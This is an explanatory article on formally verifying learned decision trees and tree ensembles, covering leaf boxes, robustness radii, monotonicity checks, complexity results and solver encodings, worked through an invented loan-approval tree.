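# Formal verification of learned decision trees and tree-structured policies

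## What a learned decision tree is and what can be asked of it

A decision tree is a model that computes its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each inner node compares one feature of the input, such as a person's income, with a fixed threshold, and each leaf holds an output, which can be a class, a number or an action. An input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test's result, and ends at a leaf. A learning algorithm picks the features and thresholds from example data. The classic method, CART, which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, grows the tree greedily from the root down. Newer programs search for the tree that best balances few errors against few leaves. Trees are popular for tabular data, partly because people can read them.

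Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input it could receive. Engineers use it for circuits and for safety-critical software, such as aircraft software. Most learned models are hard to verify this way, but a decision tree is only a finite set of comparisons. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, chose trees because their simple structure makes systematic analysis easy, though a large collection of trees can still be too complex to analyze.

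### The loan tree and its logical reading

A small invented decision tree for loan applications takes three features as input: annual income in thousands, debt as a fraction of income, and age in years.

```
n1: income ≤ 30?
  yes: n2: debt ≤ 0.4?
         yes: n3: age ≤ 25?
                yes: L1 deny
                no:  L2 approve
         no:  L3 deny
  no:  n4: debt ≤ 0.6?
         yes: L4 approve
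         no:  n5: income ≤ 25?
                yes: L5 approve
                no:  L6 deny
```

An applicant with an income of 28, debt of 0.3 and an age of 22 takes the "yes" branch at n1, n2 and n3 and lands in L1. An input lands in a given leaf exactly when it satisfies every test on the path from the root, with each "no" branch read as a negated test. The set of these inputs is the leaf box, which *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) defines by joining the conditions on the path with "and". Because each test concerns a single feature, the box is a product of intervals, one per feature.

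| Leaf | Income | Debt | Age | Output | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ≤ 30 | ≤ 0.4 | ≤ 25 | deny | 2 |
| L2 | ≤ 30 | ≤ 0.4 | > 25 | approve | 2 |
| L3 | ≤ 30 | > 0.4 | any | deny | 8 |
| L4 | > 30 | ≤ 0.6 | any | approve | 4 |
| L5 | > 30 and ≤ 25 | > 0.6 | any | approve | 0 |
| L6 | > 30 | > 0.6 | any | deny | 2 |

The last column counts cells. The income thresholds, 25 and 30, divide the income axis into three intervals, the debt thresholds divide the debt axis into three, and the age threshold divides the age axis into two, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. All applicants in a cell get the same decision because each test gives the same result for all of them. The decision is denial in 12 cells and approval in 6. This reduces an infinite space of applicants to 18 cases, and nearly all verification of trees relies on some version of this step.

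A path also reads as a logical implication. For L4 it is

$$(\text{income} > 30 \wedge \text{debt} \le 0.6) \rightarrow \text{output} = \text{approve}.$$

*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) represents a whole tree as the conjunction of these implications, one per path. In *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tree-learning tool with a built-in verifier, the tree formula is printed with "or" between the branches. Read literally, that formula is true of any input with any output, because an input that fails the tests of one path makes that path's implication true.

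The logical reading usually assumes that every input follows exactly one path and that every path has at least one input that follows it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) states both assumptions. The loan tree meets the first but not the second, because no applicant can reach L5, which requires an income above 30 at n1 and at most 25 at n5.

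Izza and colleagues point to published trees with the same defect as L5. One came from MediBoost, a tool for sorting patients into groups, and another from OSDT, a program that searches for provably optimal sparse trees. Removing such paths takes little computation. For each feature, a checker intersects all the conditions that the path puts on it. If any intersection is empty, no input can follow the path, so it can be removed.

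A leaf can also be empty in the weaker sense that no training example reaches it. Janota and Morgado (2020), in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, rule this out by requiring every leaf of a tree under construction to match at least one training example. If a leaf has no match, its class is arbitrary, and removing it doesn't change how the tree classifies the training examples, but may change decisions for other people. Suppose all past applicants with low income and low debt were over 25. Then L1 matches no training example, but the 22-year-old above still reaches it. Unlike deleting L5, which changes no decision for anyone, deleting L1 and letting n2 lead straight to L2 turns this applicant's denial into an approval.

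### Ensembles, policies and surrogates

A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so practitioners often combine many into a tree ensemble, which adds their outputs or puts them to a vote. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the ensemble averages their outputs. In gradient boosting, trees are trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the ensemble sums their outputs. The training methods differ considerably, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe that a verifier can treat the finished models almost identically, as a sum of trees followed by a last step such as division by the number of trees.

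An input to an ensemble lands in one leaf of each tree. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) treats each combination of leaves as a tuple of paths, whose box is the intersection of the boxes of those paths. Many of these intersections are empty, as L5's box is. The difficulty is that B trees of depth d can have up to $2^{d \cdot B}$ combinations, so 20 trees of depth 10 can have up to $2^{200}$.

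A tree policy is a decision tree, or an ensemble, that maps the current state of a system to an action, such as "brake", "steer left" or "approve". A surrogate tree is trained to imitate another model and offered as an explanation of it. The same tree can serve as either. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe work by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it and proved properties of the tree within seconds. If the tree then plays the game, the proofs apply to how the game is played. If the network keeps playing and the tree only explains it, the proofs apply only to the tree, and extending them to the network requires a separate argument that the two agree.

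### Three kinds of question

Many questions about a tree concern only which output it gives for each input. For example, one can ask whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a denial, or whether a given decision is robust, meaning that no small change to the applicant's data would alter it. Robustness has to refer to particular inputs, because any classifier with more than one output on a continuous range has borders where a small change alters the output. With debt of 0.5, for instance, an income of 30 leads to denial and an income of 30.01 to approval. One can compute the distance from a given applicant to the nearest border, which is called the robustness radius.

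Other questions concern the tree's structure, such as which tests stand above which, whether some path tests the same feature twice, or whether an approving leaf hangs below a certain branch. Logics that quantify over the nodes of a tree can express these questions. The answers can change while the function stays the same, as L5 shows. Deleting n5 and L5 and attaching L6 directly to the "no" branch of n4 leaves every applicant's decision unchanged. But the original tree has a path that tests income twice and an approving leaf below debt > 0.6, and the new tree has neither. The cell count also depends on the tree's structure. Removing the income threshold of 25 leaves 12 cells, of which 5 lead to approval, so the approved share of cells rises from a third to five twelfths although no decision changed.

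Dead leaves are only one source of the gap. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) starts with two trees for the condition "x₁ and x₂", one testing x₁ first and the other x₂ first. They compute the same function, but a standard measure of feature importance ranks the two features differently in each. If x₁ is missing and x₂ is false, only the second tree gives an answer. Similarly, if an applicant in the loan tree has debt of 0.7 and no recorded income, evaluation stops at n1, although every possible income would lead to denial.

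Different trees can compute the same function. For the COMPAS data on re-arrest after prison, McTavish and colleagues enumerated all trees of nearly optimal quality and found about 12,800 on average, but only about 2,100 when they counted trees with the same function as one. So a statement such as "the model tests income first" may be true only of the particular tree the learning program produced, since another tree for the same function could test debt first.

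Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, decide whether two trees compute the same function by comparing them path by path. For every pair of paths with different outputs, one from each tree, they check whether some input could follow both. If they find such an input, the trees differ. Otherwise, the trees are equivalent. The loan tree and its version without n5 have 15 pairs to check, and no input can follow both paths in any of them, so the two trees are equivalent.

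The remaining kind of question is about how the tree acts in an environment. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that an ensemble is a pure function, so it has no states of its own to explore. But when a tree is used as a policy, its actions help determine which states it receives next. Suppose each approved loan raises the applicant's debt by 0.1 and the applicant comes back the next year. The tree approves someone with an income of 40 and debt of 0.55, then denies them when they return with debt of 0.65. Whether the lender's approvals can push a customer's debt past 0.6 depends on both the tree and the rule by which debt grows, so it can't be determined from the tree alone.

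### From testing to proof

Testing a model on sample inputs can expose faults but cannot show that there are none. The vehicle-collision study by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gives an idea of how much testing can miss. They trained random forests to predict whether two moving vehicles would collide, then checked for each test case whether any disturbance smaller than 0.05 in the inputs (which mostly ranged from 0 to 1) could produce a wrong answer. A forest of 20 trees with depth 10 was right on 90.4% of the test cases, but stayed right under every such disturbance on only 48.9%. With 25 trees of depth 20, accuracy rose to 94.5% but the robust share fell to 29.6%, so choosing between the two forests by test accuracy would have meant picking the less robust one.

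A proof must cover all inputs instead of a sample, usually by searching for a violation. Sato and colleagues combine the model's formula, the negation of the desired property and the limits of the input range into one formula and pass it to a solver. For the loan tree, suppose the property is that nobody with debt above 0.6 gets a loan. The solver then searches for an applicant with debt above 0.6 and the output "approve". L2 and L4 require lower debt and L5 requires an impossible income, so the formula has no solution, which proves the property. If the property is instead that everyone with debt of at most 0.4 gets a loan, the solver finds a counterexample, such as the 22-year-old with an income of 28, which anyone can check by following the tree's branches.

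SAT and SMT solvers do this work. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment makes it true. If so, it returns the assignment. If not, most solvers can return a subset of the constraints that contradict each other. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as income > 30. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies an SMT solver to models of how the ground shifts sideways in earthquakes. Most of its specifications can be checked with a single query about one input. Checking that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk requires two copies of the input in the formula, and took 480 seconds with the direct encoding.

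A verifier is sound if its verdict "the property holds" is always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds and refutes every one that fails. A crude checker for the rule about debt above 0.6 might look for approving leaves whose debt condition allows such values and ignore the other features. This checker is sound because it would never pass a tree that breaks the rule, but it is incomplete because it would flag L5 and fail to confirm the rule for the loan tree, which obeys it.

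Bride and colleagues check a specification against each tree of an ensemble separately, accepting that some results will be inconclusive so that they can handle very large models. If every tree complies, so does the ensemble, but one violating tree doesn't show that the ensemble violates the specification, since the other trees may outvote it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, start with a rough estimate of the outputs and let the property checker return "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If the result is "unsure", their tool splits the input region along the boxes of one more tree and tries again. The estimate is exact after the last tree, so the procedure is complete as well as sound.

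Soundness also depends on the arithmetic, because a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. For example, adding up the trees' outputs and then dividing can round differently from dividing each output first. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore made their verifier use the same number format and order of operations as the libraries that had trained the models.

Complexity theory studies how long a complete check may take. It sorts problems by how the effort needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

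A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Verifying the robustness of a single tree is in P, and according to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), the time grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* classifies exact robustness verification for tree ensembles as NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

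A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size, with no limit on time. The standard example is deciding whether a formula that alternates "for every" and "there is" is true. Most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

These classes describe worst cases, which real trees may never come near, but a poorly chosen method can hit its own worst case even when the problem is easy. McTavish and colleagues identify trees that compute the same function by rewriting each one as a shortest possible logical formula, which works well for small trees but can take exponential time in general. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built trees to trigger that exponential case. They stopped the rewriting of a 45-node tree after 150,000 seconds, while their own path-by-path comparison handled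 trees of 6,003 nodes in 469 seconds.

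## Checking one tree by going through its leaves

Most questions about the function a single tree computes can be answered exactly and quickly, because every input lies in exactly one non-empty leaf box and all inputs in a box get the same output. A checker examines each leaf once for a question about one input at a time, and each pair of leaves for a question that compares two inputs. With m leaves and d features, these checks take about m·d and m²·d steps respectively, so both run in polynomial time.

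Readable rules alone would not be enough for this kind of check. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine queries about classifiers with yes-or-no features, such as whether a feature is irrelevant or which features to change to alter a decision with the fewest changes. Decision trees allow efficient algorithms for all nine, but lists of approval rules joined by "or" allow none, unless P = NP. Such a list resembles the approving leaves of a tree, but its rules may overlap and it contains no rules for denial. A tree also has leaves for denials, so a denied applicant can be found by going through them, whereas with a list one must find a combination of feature values that no rule covers.

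The result of Audemard and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to numeric features because it assumes that no variable appears twice on a path and that variables can take any combination of values. If "income ≤ 30" and "income ≤ 25" become two separate yes-or-no variables, "no" to the first and "yes" to the second counts as a valid combination, so L5 seems reachable even though no income satisfies both answers. The boxes prevent this mistake because they keep both tests on the same income axis.

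### Computing the boxes

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* computes all the boxes in one traversal of the tree, starting at the root. Each node has an interval (l, r] for every feature, and at the root every interval covers the whole number line. When a node tests whether feature t is at most η, the "yes" child gets the upper bound min(r, η) for that feature and the "no" child gets the lower bound max(l, η). Both children keep all other bounds from their parent.

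In the loan tree, the "no" branch of n1 changes the income interval to (30, ∞), and the "no" branch of n4 changes the debt interval to (0.6, ∞). At n5, the "yes" branch lowers the upper bound for income to 25, which leaves (30, 25]. An interval is empty when its lower bound is at least as large as its upper bound, so the walk can drop L5 when it gets there. If the empty interval had appeared higher up, the walk could have dropped the subtree below it.

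A checker can also start from the range of allowed inputs instead of the whole number line. If the lender only accepts applicants aged 18 or over, a leaf for applicants under 16 is unreachable even though its tests don't contradict each other. If age is recorded in whole years, no applicant falls in the interval (25, 25.5], but a checker that treats age as a real number would keep a leaf for that interval as reachable.

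### The robustness radius

The robustness radius depends on how one measures the distance to the nearest border. The usual measure is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change in any one feature between two inputs, even when several features change at once.

For an input x and a box with intervals $(l_t, r_t]$, the gap in feature t is the amount by which $x_t$ lies outside its interval:

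$$g_t = \max(0,\; l_t - x_t,\; x_t - r_t).$$

Because the box is a product of intervals, each feature can close its own gap without affecting the others. The distance to the box is therefore the largest gap, and the radius is the smallest such distance over the non-empty leaves whose output differs from that of x:

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\substack{B \neq \emptyset \\ f(B) \neq f(x)}} \; \max_t \; g_t(x, B).$$

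An applicant with an income of 32, debt of 0.5 and an age of 40 reaches L4 and gets the loan. Only L1, L3 and L6 are relevant, since L2 also leads to approval and L5 is empty.

| Denying leaf | Income gap | Debt gap | Age gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.1 | 15 | 15 |
| L3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| L6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The radius is 0.1, and the nearest denial lies in L6. The tree still approves at a debt of exactly 0.6 and denies above that. At the border with L3, however, an income of exactly 30 already leads to denial. Whether a change of exactly the radius can alter the output thus depends on which side of the nearest border includes the threshold.

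*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* also gives a version of the calculation that doesn't store the boxes. It passes the largest gap found so far from each node to its children, which makes the running time proportional to the number of nodes instead of the number of nodes times the number of features. On the way to L1, the largest gap is 2 at n2, still 2 at n3, and 15 at the leaf. It never falls on the way down, so a search that has already found L6 at 0.1 can skip everything below n2.

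*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) computes the same radius by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, for each leaf. The program finds the closest input that satisfies every test on the path to that leaf, although the paper prints "max" where this requires "min". For a tree that plays Pong, the computation took under three seconds per state. When each test uses a single feature, the largest gap is the linear program's optimal value, so a general solver is unnecessary.

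### Units and scaling

The radius of 0.1 is hard to interpret because it applies to three different units at once. It guarantees approval if debt changes by up to ten percentage points, income by up to 100 units of currency and age by up to about five weeks. That range is wide for debt but too small to be of much use for income. The radius also depends on the units in which the lender records the data. If debt is recorded in percent instead of as a fraction, the distance to L6 becomes 10, the radius becomes 2 and the nearest denial leaf becomes L3, although neither the applicant nor the lender's rules have changed.

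The usual remedy is to divide each gap by a scale for its feature before taking the largest. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 100, debt ranges from 0 to 1, and ages span 50 years. L1 is then at a distance of 0.3, L3 at 0.02 and L6 at 0.1, so the radius is 0.02. The decision is now most sensitive to income, where a fall of 2% of the range is enough for a denial.

Scaling also makes it more important to discard empty leaves. Take a denied applicant with an income of 32, debt of 0.9 and an age of 40. The nearest approval is in L4, at a scaled distance of 0.3. A checker that kept the empty leaf L5 would report 0.07, the scaled gap between incomes of 32 and 25. But an applicant with an income of 25 and debt of 0.9 reaches L3, which also denies.

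*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* scales every feature to between 0 and 1 so that results for different datasets are comparable. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani likewise describe their margin of 0.05 for the vehicle data as a 5% change. The rotation speed inputs in that data run from −1 to 1, so the margin is only 2.5% of their range.

A single extreme value can stretch the range used for scaling. If one past applicant had an income of 1,000, the scaled income gap would shrink from 0.02 to 0.002. For categorical features, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, number the categories in order and note that this distorts distances. If renting is 0, owning is 1 and living with family is 2, then moving from renting to living with family counts as twice the change of moving from renting to owning.

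There is also no standard for how large the radius, the size of the allowed change, should be. Gerlach and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, researchers had chosen it arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead searched for the radius at which an ordinary random forest loses about a tenth of its accuracy. It was 0.06 for German credit data, roughly 400 times the value of about 0.00015 for a fraud-detection dataset. This method adapts the radius to the model's weakness, but a lender can't use it to determine which changes are realistic.

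For the loan tree, a more meaningful scale would be the error the lender expects in each feature. Suppose the lender expects errors of up to 1 in income and 0.02 in debt, and knows ages exactly. Then L3 is at distance 2, L6 is at distance 5, and L1 is out of reach because it requires a different age. The radius of 2 means that errors smaller than twice the expected size cannot change the approval.

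### Fixing some features and freeing others

The same leaf-by-leaf search works for any box of inputs, not just those that represent small changes. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* uses it to find features that cannot alter a given prediction. The checker lets one feature take every possible value, holds the others fixed, and looks for a leaf with a different output.

For the applicant with an income of 32, debt of 0.5 and an age of 40, changing only the age never leads out of L4. Lowering the income leads to L3, and raising the debt leads to L6. Age is therefore the only feature that cannot alter this approval on its own. An ordinary importance score can't establish this, because it gives each feature one number for the whole model, not a guarantee about a particular applicant. Fixing income and debt at these values guarantees the approval, and the minimal explanations discussed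 later build on that idea.

### Comparing pairs of leaves

Some properties concern all applicants and compare the tree's decisions on two inputs. A tree is monotone in income if raising an applicant's income, with everything else fixed, never turns an approval into a denial. In *Monotonic classification*, Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018) cite credit rating and bankruptcy prediction as fields where models need this kind of property.

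A violation needs an approving leaf A and a denying leaf B, both non-empty, with one applicant in each who differ only in income, the denied one having the higher income. For a feature j, such a pair of applicants exists exactly when

$$l_j^A < r_j^B \quad\text{and}\quad \max(l_t^A, l_t^B) < \min(r_t^A, r_t^B) \ \text{ for every } t \neq j.$$

The first condition means that some value of feature j in A lies below some value in B. The second means that the two boxes overlap in every other feature, so the two applicants can have the same values for those features.

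The loan tree has two non-empty approving leaves and three denying ones, which makes six pairs to check:

- L2 and L1 have no age in common.
- L2 and L3, L2 and L6, and L4 and L6 have no debt level in common.
- L4 overlaps with L1 and with L3 in both debt and age, but all of L4's incomes are above 30 and all of theirs are at most 30.

No pair meets both conditions, so the tree is monotone in income. If the checker had kept L5, it would have wrongly reported a violation, because L5 appears to approve people with high debt and an income above 30, while L6 denies them at even higher incomes.

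A small change to the tree would produce a violation. If n4 tested for debt of at most 0.3 instead of 0.6, L2 and L6 would overlap in debt between 0.3 and 0.4. The overlapping intervals directly give a counterexample, a 40-year-old with debt of 0.35 who would get the loan with an income of 28 but be refused it with an income of 31.

Comparing branches in pairs dates back to at least 1995. Cano and colleagues describe a learning method by Arie Ben-David that uses a square table to mark each pair of branches that violates monotonicity with a 1. The method uses a score based on this table while growing the tree, but the finished tree can still contain violations, so proving that it is monotone would require checking it again.

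More recent work often relies on samples instead. *Talking Trees* (2025) uses the OpenAI language model GPT-5 to build decision trees that respect monotonicity constraints. Its evaluation tries 100 values of the constrained feature for each test example and counts the examples with at least one violation. In the altered loan tree, this method could find the fault only if the test data included someone over 25 with debt between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas the pairwise check finds it regardless of the test data. Unlike a yes-or-no check, however, sampling estimates how many people a violation affects.

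Two other questions need only a different condition on each pair:

| Question | Pairs to compare | What refutes the property |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tree monotone in feature j? | an approving leaf A and a denying leaf B | overlap in all features except j, with part of A below part of B in j |
| Is the output independent of feature j? | leaves with different outputs | overlap in all features except j |
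| Do two trees compute the same function? | one leaf from each tree, with different outputs | overlap in all features |

The tree's output depends on age because leaves L1 and L2 overlap in income and debt but give different outputs. They are the only such pair, so age matters for exactly the applicants with income up to 30 and debt up to 0.4. Searching the tree for the word "age" would show that it tests age but not which applicants the test affects, and would also flag a test whose two branches lead to the same decisions. Even full independence from age wouldn't rule out indirect effects through income, which may depend on age.

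The equivalence check is Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's path-by-path comparison, which also shows where two versions of a model differ. Suppose the lender lowers the age threshold from 25 to 23. The old L1 and the new L2 are then the only overlapping leaves with different outputs. The new version therefore changes the decision only for applicants aged over 23 and up to 25 with an income of at most 30 and debt of at most 0.4, who now get the loan.

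A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs of leaves. With 20 features, checking every pair takes at most about ten million interval comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

### Where the method stops working

The method relies on leaf regions being products of intervals. A test that combines several features, such as "income > 100 × debt", cuts the input space at an angle, so checking each feature separately is no longer enough. Suppose a path requires this test to hold along with income ≤ 30 and debt > 0.4. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot, because debt above 0.4 would require an income above 40. For linear tests, a linear program for each leaf or pair of leaves can still do the check in polynomial time. Tests that multiply features together can make it hard even to decide whether a leaf is empty. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani restrict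 their method to single-feature tests, which they note are the norm in current tree-ensemble software.

Leaves can also contain formulas instead of fixed outputs. If a leaf sets the interest rate as a linear function of income and debt, two applicants in the same leaf can get different rates, and a single leaf can violate monotonicity. The checker then has to compare the formulas over the boxes, and robustness needs a tolerance, since almost any change to the inputs alters the rate slightly. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with linear functions at its leaves to balance a pole on a moving cart. Stability also depends on how the cart and pole move, so they used optimization over polynomials to prove it.

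In principle, a checker can merge an ensemble of trees into one large tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Every check described above would work on the merged tree, but it can have a leaf for every combination of leaves in the ensemble, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine of their queries are NP-hard for random forests and boosted trees.

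## Checking ensembles of trees

Each tree added to an ensemble multiplies the number of leaf combinations that a checker may have to consider. Verification methods differ mainly in how early they discard combinations that are impossible or cannot affect the answer.

An invented ensemble for the loan data has three trees with one test each. Each tree contributes a score, and the lender approves applicants whose total score is above zero.

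| Tree | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income ≤ 30 | −1 | +2 |
| B | debt ≤ 0.6 | +1 | −2 |
| C | income ≤ 25 | +1 | −1 |

Two of the eight combinations of leaves are impossible because they require an income above 30 for A and at most 25 for C. Suppose the lender wants a proof that nobody with debt above 0.6 gets a loan. Such applicants get −2 from B. Adding the best scores from A and C gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which would mean approval, but no applicant can get both scores. The highest total these applicants can get is −1, at incomes above 30, so the property holds.

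### Why the problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that no method can settle such questions quickly for every ensemble unless P = NP. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

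The translation uses one feature per variable, where a value above 0.5 stands for "true", and one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, and only one path makes the clause false. If the formula has m clauses, that path ends in a leaf with the value −m, and all other leaves have the value 1. For the clause "p or not q or r" in a formula with 13 clauses, the path is "p false, q true, r false" and its leaf has the value −13.

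If an assignment makes every clause true, each tree outputs 1 and the total is m. If it makes at least one clause false, the total is at most

$$(m-1) - m = -1.$$

The ensemble therefore has a positive total for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast way to prove that an ensemble's total is never positive would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Deciding whether some input gives a positive total is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed input by running it through the trees.

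The problem remains hard even when only small changes to the input are allowed. When every feature is exactly 0.5, every variable is false, but any increase in a feature pushes it over its threshold. Even a tiny box around this input therefore contains inputs representing every possible assignment. Unless the original input already satisfies the formula, its classification is robust exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

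The trees in this proof are only three levels deep. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that the hardness largely carries over to trees with a single test, though much depends on how changes to the input are measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, each feature can move independently within its own range, so a checker can find the worst value for each feature separately and add up the results. If the features instead share one limit, such as a cap on the sum of all changes, the attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. This is the knapsack problem of choosing among items with different values and weights under a weight limit, and it is NP-hard.

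### Encodings for general solvers

One way to verify an ensemble is to translate it into a form that powerful existing solvers can handle. Kantchelian and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Given an ensemble and a starting example, their method finds the nearest example that the ensemble classifies differently.

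The encoding has a 0-or-1 variable for each distinct test. In the loan ensemble, let $p_{30}$ be 1 if income is at most 30, $p_{25}$ be 1 if income is at most 25, and $q$ be 1 if debt is at most 0.6. An income of at most 25 is also at most 30, so the encoding needs the constraint

$$p_{25} \le p_{30}.$$

Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. With subscripts y and n for the "yes" and "no" leaves, the three trees give

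$$a_y = p_{30},\quad b_y = q,\quad c_y = p_{25},\qquad a_y + a_n = b_y + b_n = c_y + c_n = 1.$$

To look for an approved applicant with debt above 0.6, one sets $q = 0$ and requires a positive total:

$$(-a_y + 2a_n) + (b_y - 2b_n) + (c_y - c_n) > 0.$$

Substituting the test variables turns the left side into $-1 - 3p_{30} + 2p_{25}$. Since $p_{25}$ is at most $p_{30}$, this is never more than −1, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds. Without the constraint $p_{25} \le p_{30}$, the solver could set $p_{25} = 1$ and $p_{30} = 0$ and report a total of 1 for an applicant who cannot exist.

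Trees with several levels need two further constraints per inner node. The node's test variable must be 1 if the active leaf lies below the "yes" branch and 0 if it lies below the "no" branch. The encoding grows linearly with the size of the ensemble.

The same variables can express distances. For an applicant with an income of 32, the smallest change in income is 0 if income stays above 30, 2 if it falls to 30, and 7 if it falls to 25. The expression $2p_{30} + 5p_{25}$ gives all three values. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the encoding adds one variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and the solver minimizes it. Users can also add facts about the data, such as that exactly one of the features "rents", "owns" and "lives with family" is 1.

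An SMT solver can use a similar translation, but it works more directly with logical formulas, such as the path implications that Sato and colleagues use. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, whereas most MILP solvers use rounded numbers and allow small violations of the constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a margin of 0.0001 when an input has to cross a threshold. That margin would be two-thirds of the 0.00015 change that Gerlach and colleagues allowed in their fraud data.

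Solving the encoded problem can take exponential time. A MILP solver tries both values of a test variable, then both values of another, and discards a branch when a simplified version of the problem shows that the branch cannot contain a better solution. Kantchelian and colleagues used this method on ensembles that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They found the nearest misclassified image for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. On another boosted ensemble, with 1,000 trees of depth 6 trained to resist changes to a few pixels, the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core processor.

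### Splitting the inputs only where necessary

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built a dedicated tool, VoTE, instead of using a general solver. It takes an ensemble, a region of inputs and a program that checks the property. VoTE estimates the range of possible outputs over the region. Whenever the estimate is too rough to decide whether the property holds, it splits the region along the boxes of one more tree.

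For loan applicants with debt above 0.6, the first estimate puts the total between −4 and 1, which is inconclusive. Splitting along tree A gives two regions. For incomes up to 30, the total is between −4 and −2. For higher incomes, tree C can only contribute −1, so the total is −1. Both regions satisfy the property, so VoTE can stop without splitting along the other trees.

The order of the trees affects how long this takes. Splitting along B first would achieve nothing, because everyone in the region gets the same score from B. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that any order gives a correct result, and that VoTE takes the trees in the order they appear in the model file.

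VoTE finishes one region before starting the next, and it never makes more nested splits than there are trees. Its memory use therefore grows only linearly with the number of trees. VoTE can also analyze separate regions on separate processors, so it can check the robustness of many test examples at once.

Running time is the main limit, since the number of regions can still grow exponentially. In their 2019 experiments, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found VoTE practical for up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20 on data with few features, but less practical on images with hundreds of pixels. They also used the 2021 version to check ten properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original system was a set of neural networks whose training data was not public, so they trained the trees on the networks' outputs. The proofs therefore cover only the trees, as with the tree extracted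 from the Pong network.

They also found that comparing verifiers fairly takes some care. A rival tool, Silva, stored leaf values as 32-bit integers and converted them during the analysis, while VoTE used 64-bit floating-point numbers. The researchers had to add the same conversion to VoTE before they could be sure both tools were analyzing the same model.

### Compatible leaves as a clique problem

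*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* restates the question as a graph problem. Each leaf that the allowed inputs can reach becomes a node, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap. A possible combination is then a clique (a set of nodes in which every two are connected) with one leaf from each tree.

This works because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. For a single feature, take intervals $(l_i, r_i]$ of which every two overlap. The interval with the highest lower bound overlaps with the interval that has the lowest upper bound, so

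$$\max_i l_i < \min_i r_i.$$

Every value above the largest lower bound and up to the smallest upper bound lies in all the intervals. The same argument applies to each feature, so choosing one such value per feature gives a point in every box. Checking pairs of leaves is therefore enough to show that a whole combination is possible. The argument fails for tests that combine features, such as the earlier "income > 100 × debt".

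The graph also shows when exact verification is feasible. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time needed is at most on the order of

$$\min\{\,n^K,\; (2Kn)^d\,\}.$$

The second term is polynomial when the number of features is fixed. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each and the three features of the loan data, it is about 33 billion, whereas $16^{100}$ is far too large for any computer to handle. For a small image with 784 pixels, the second term no longer helps.

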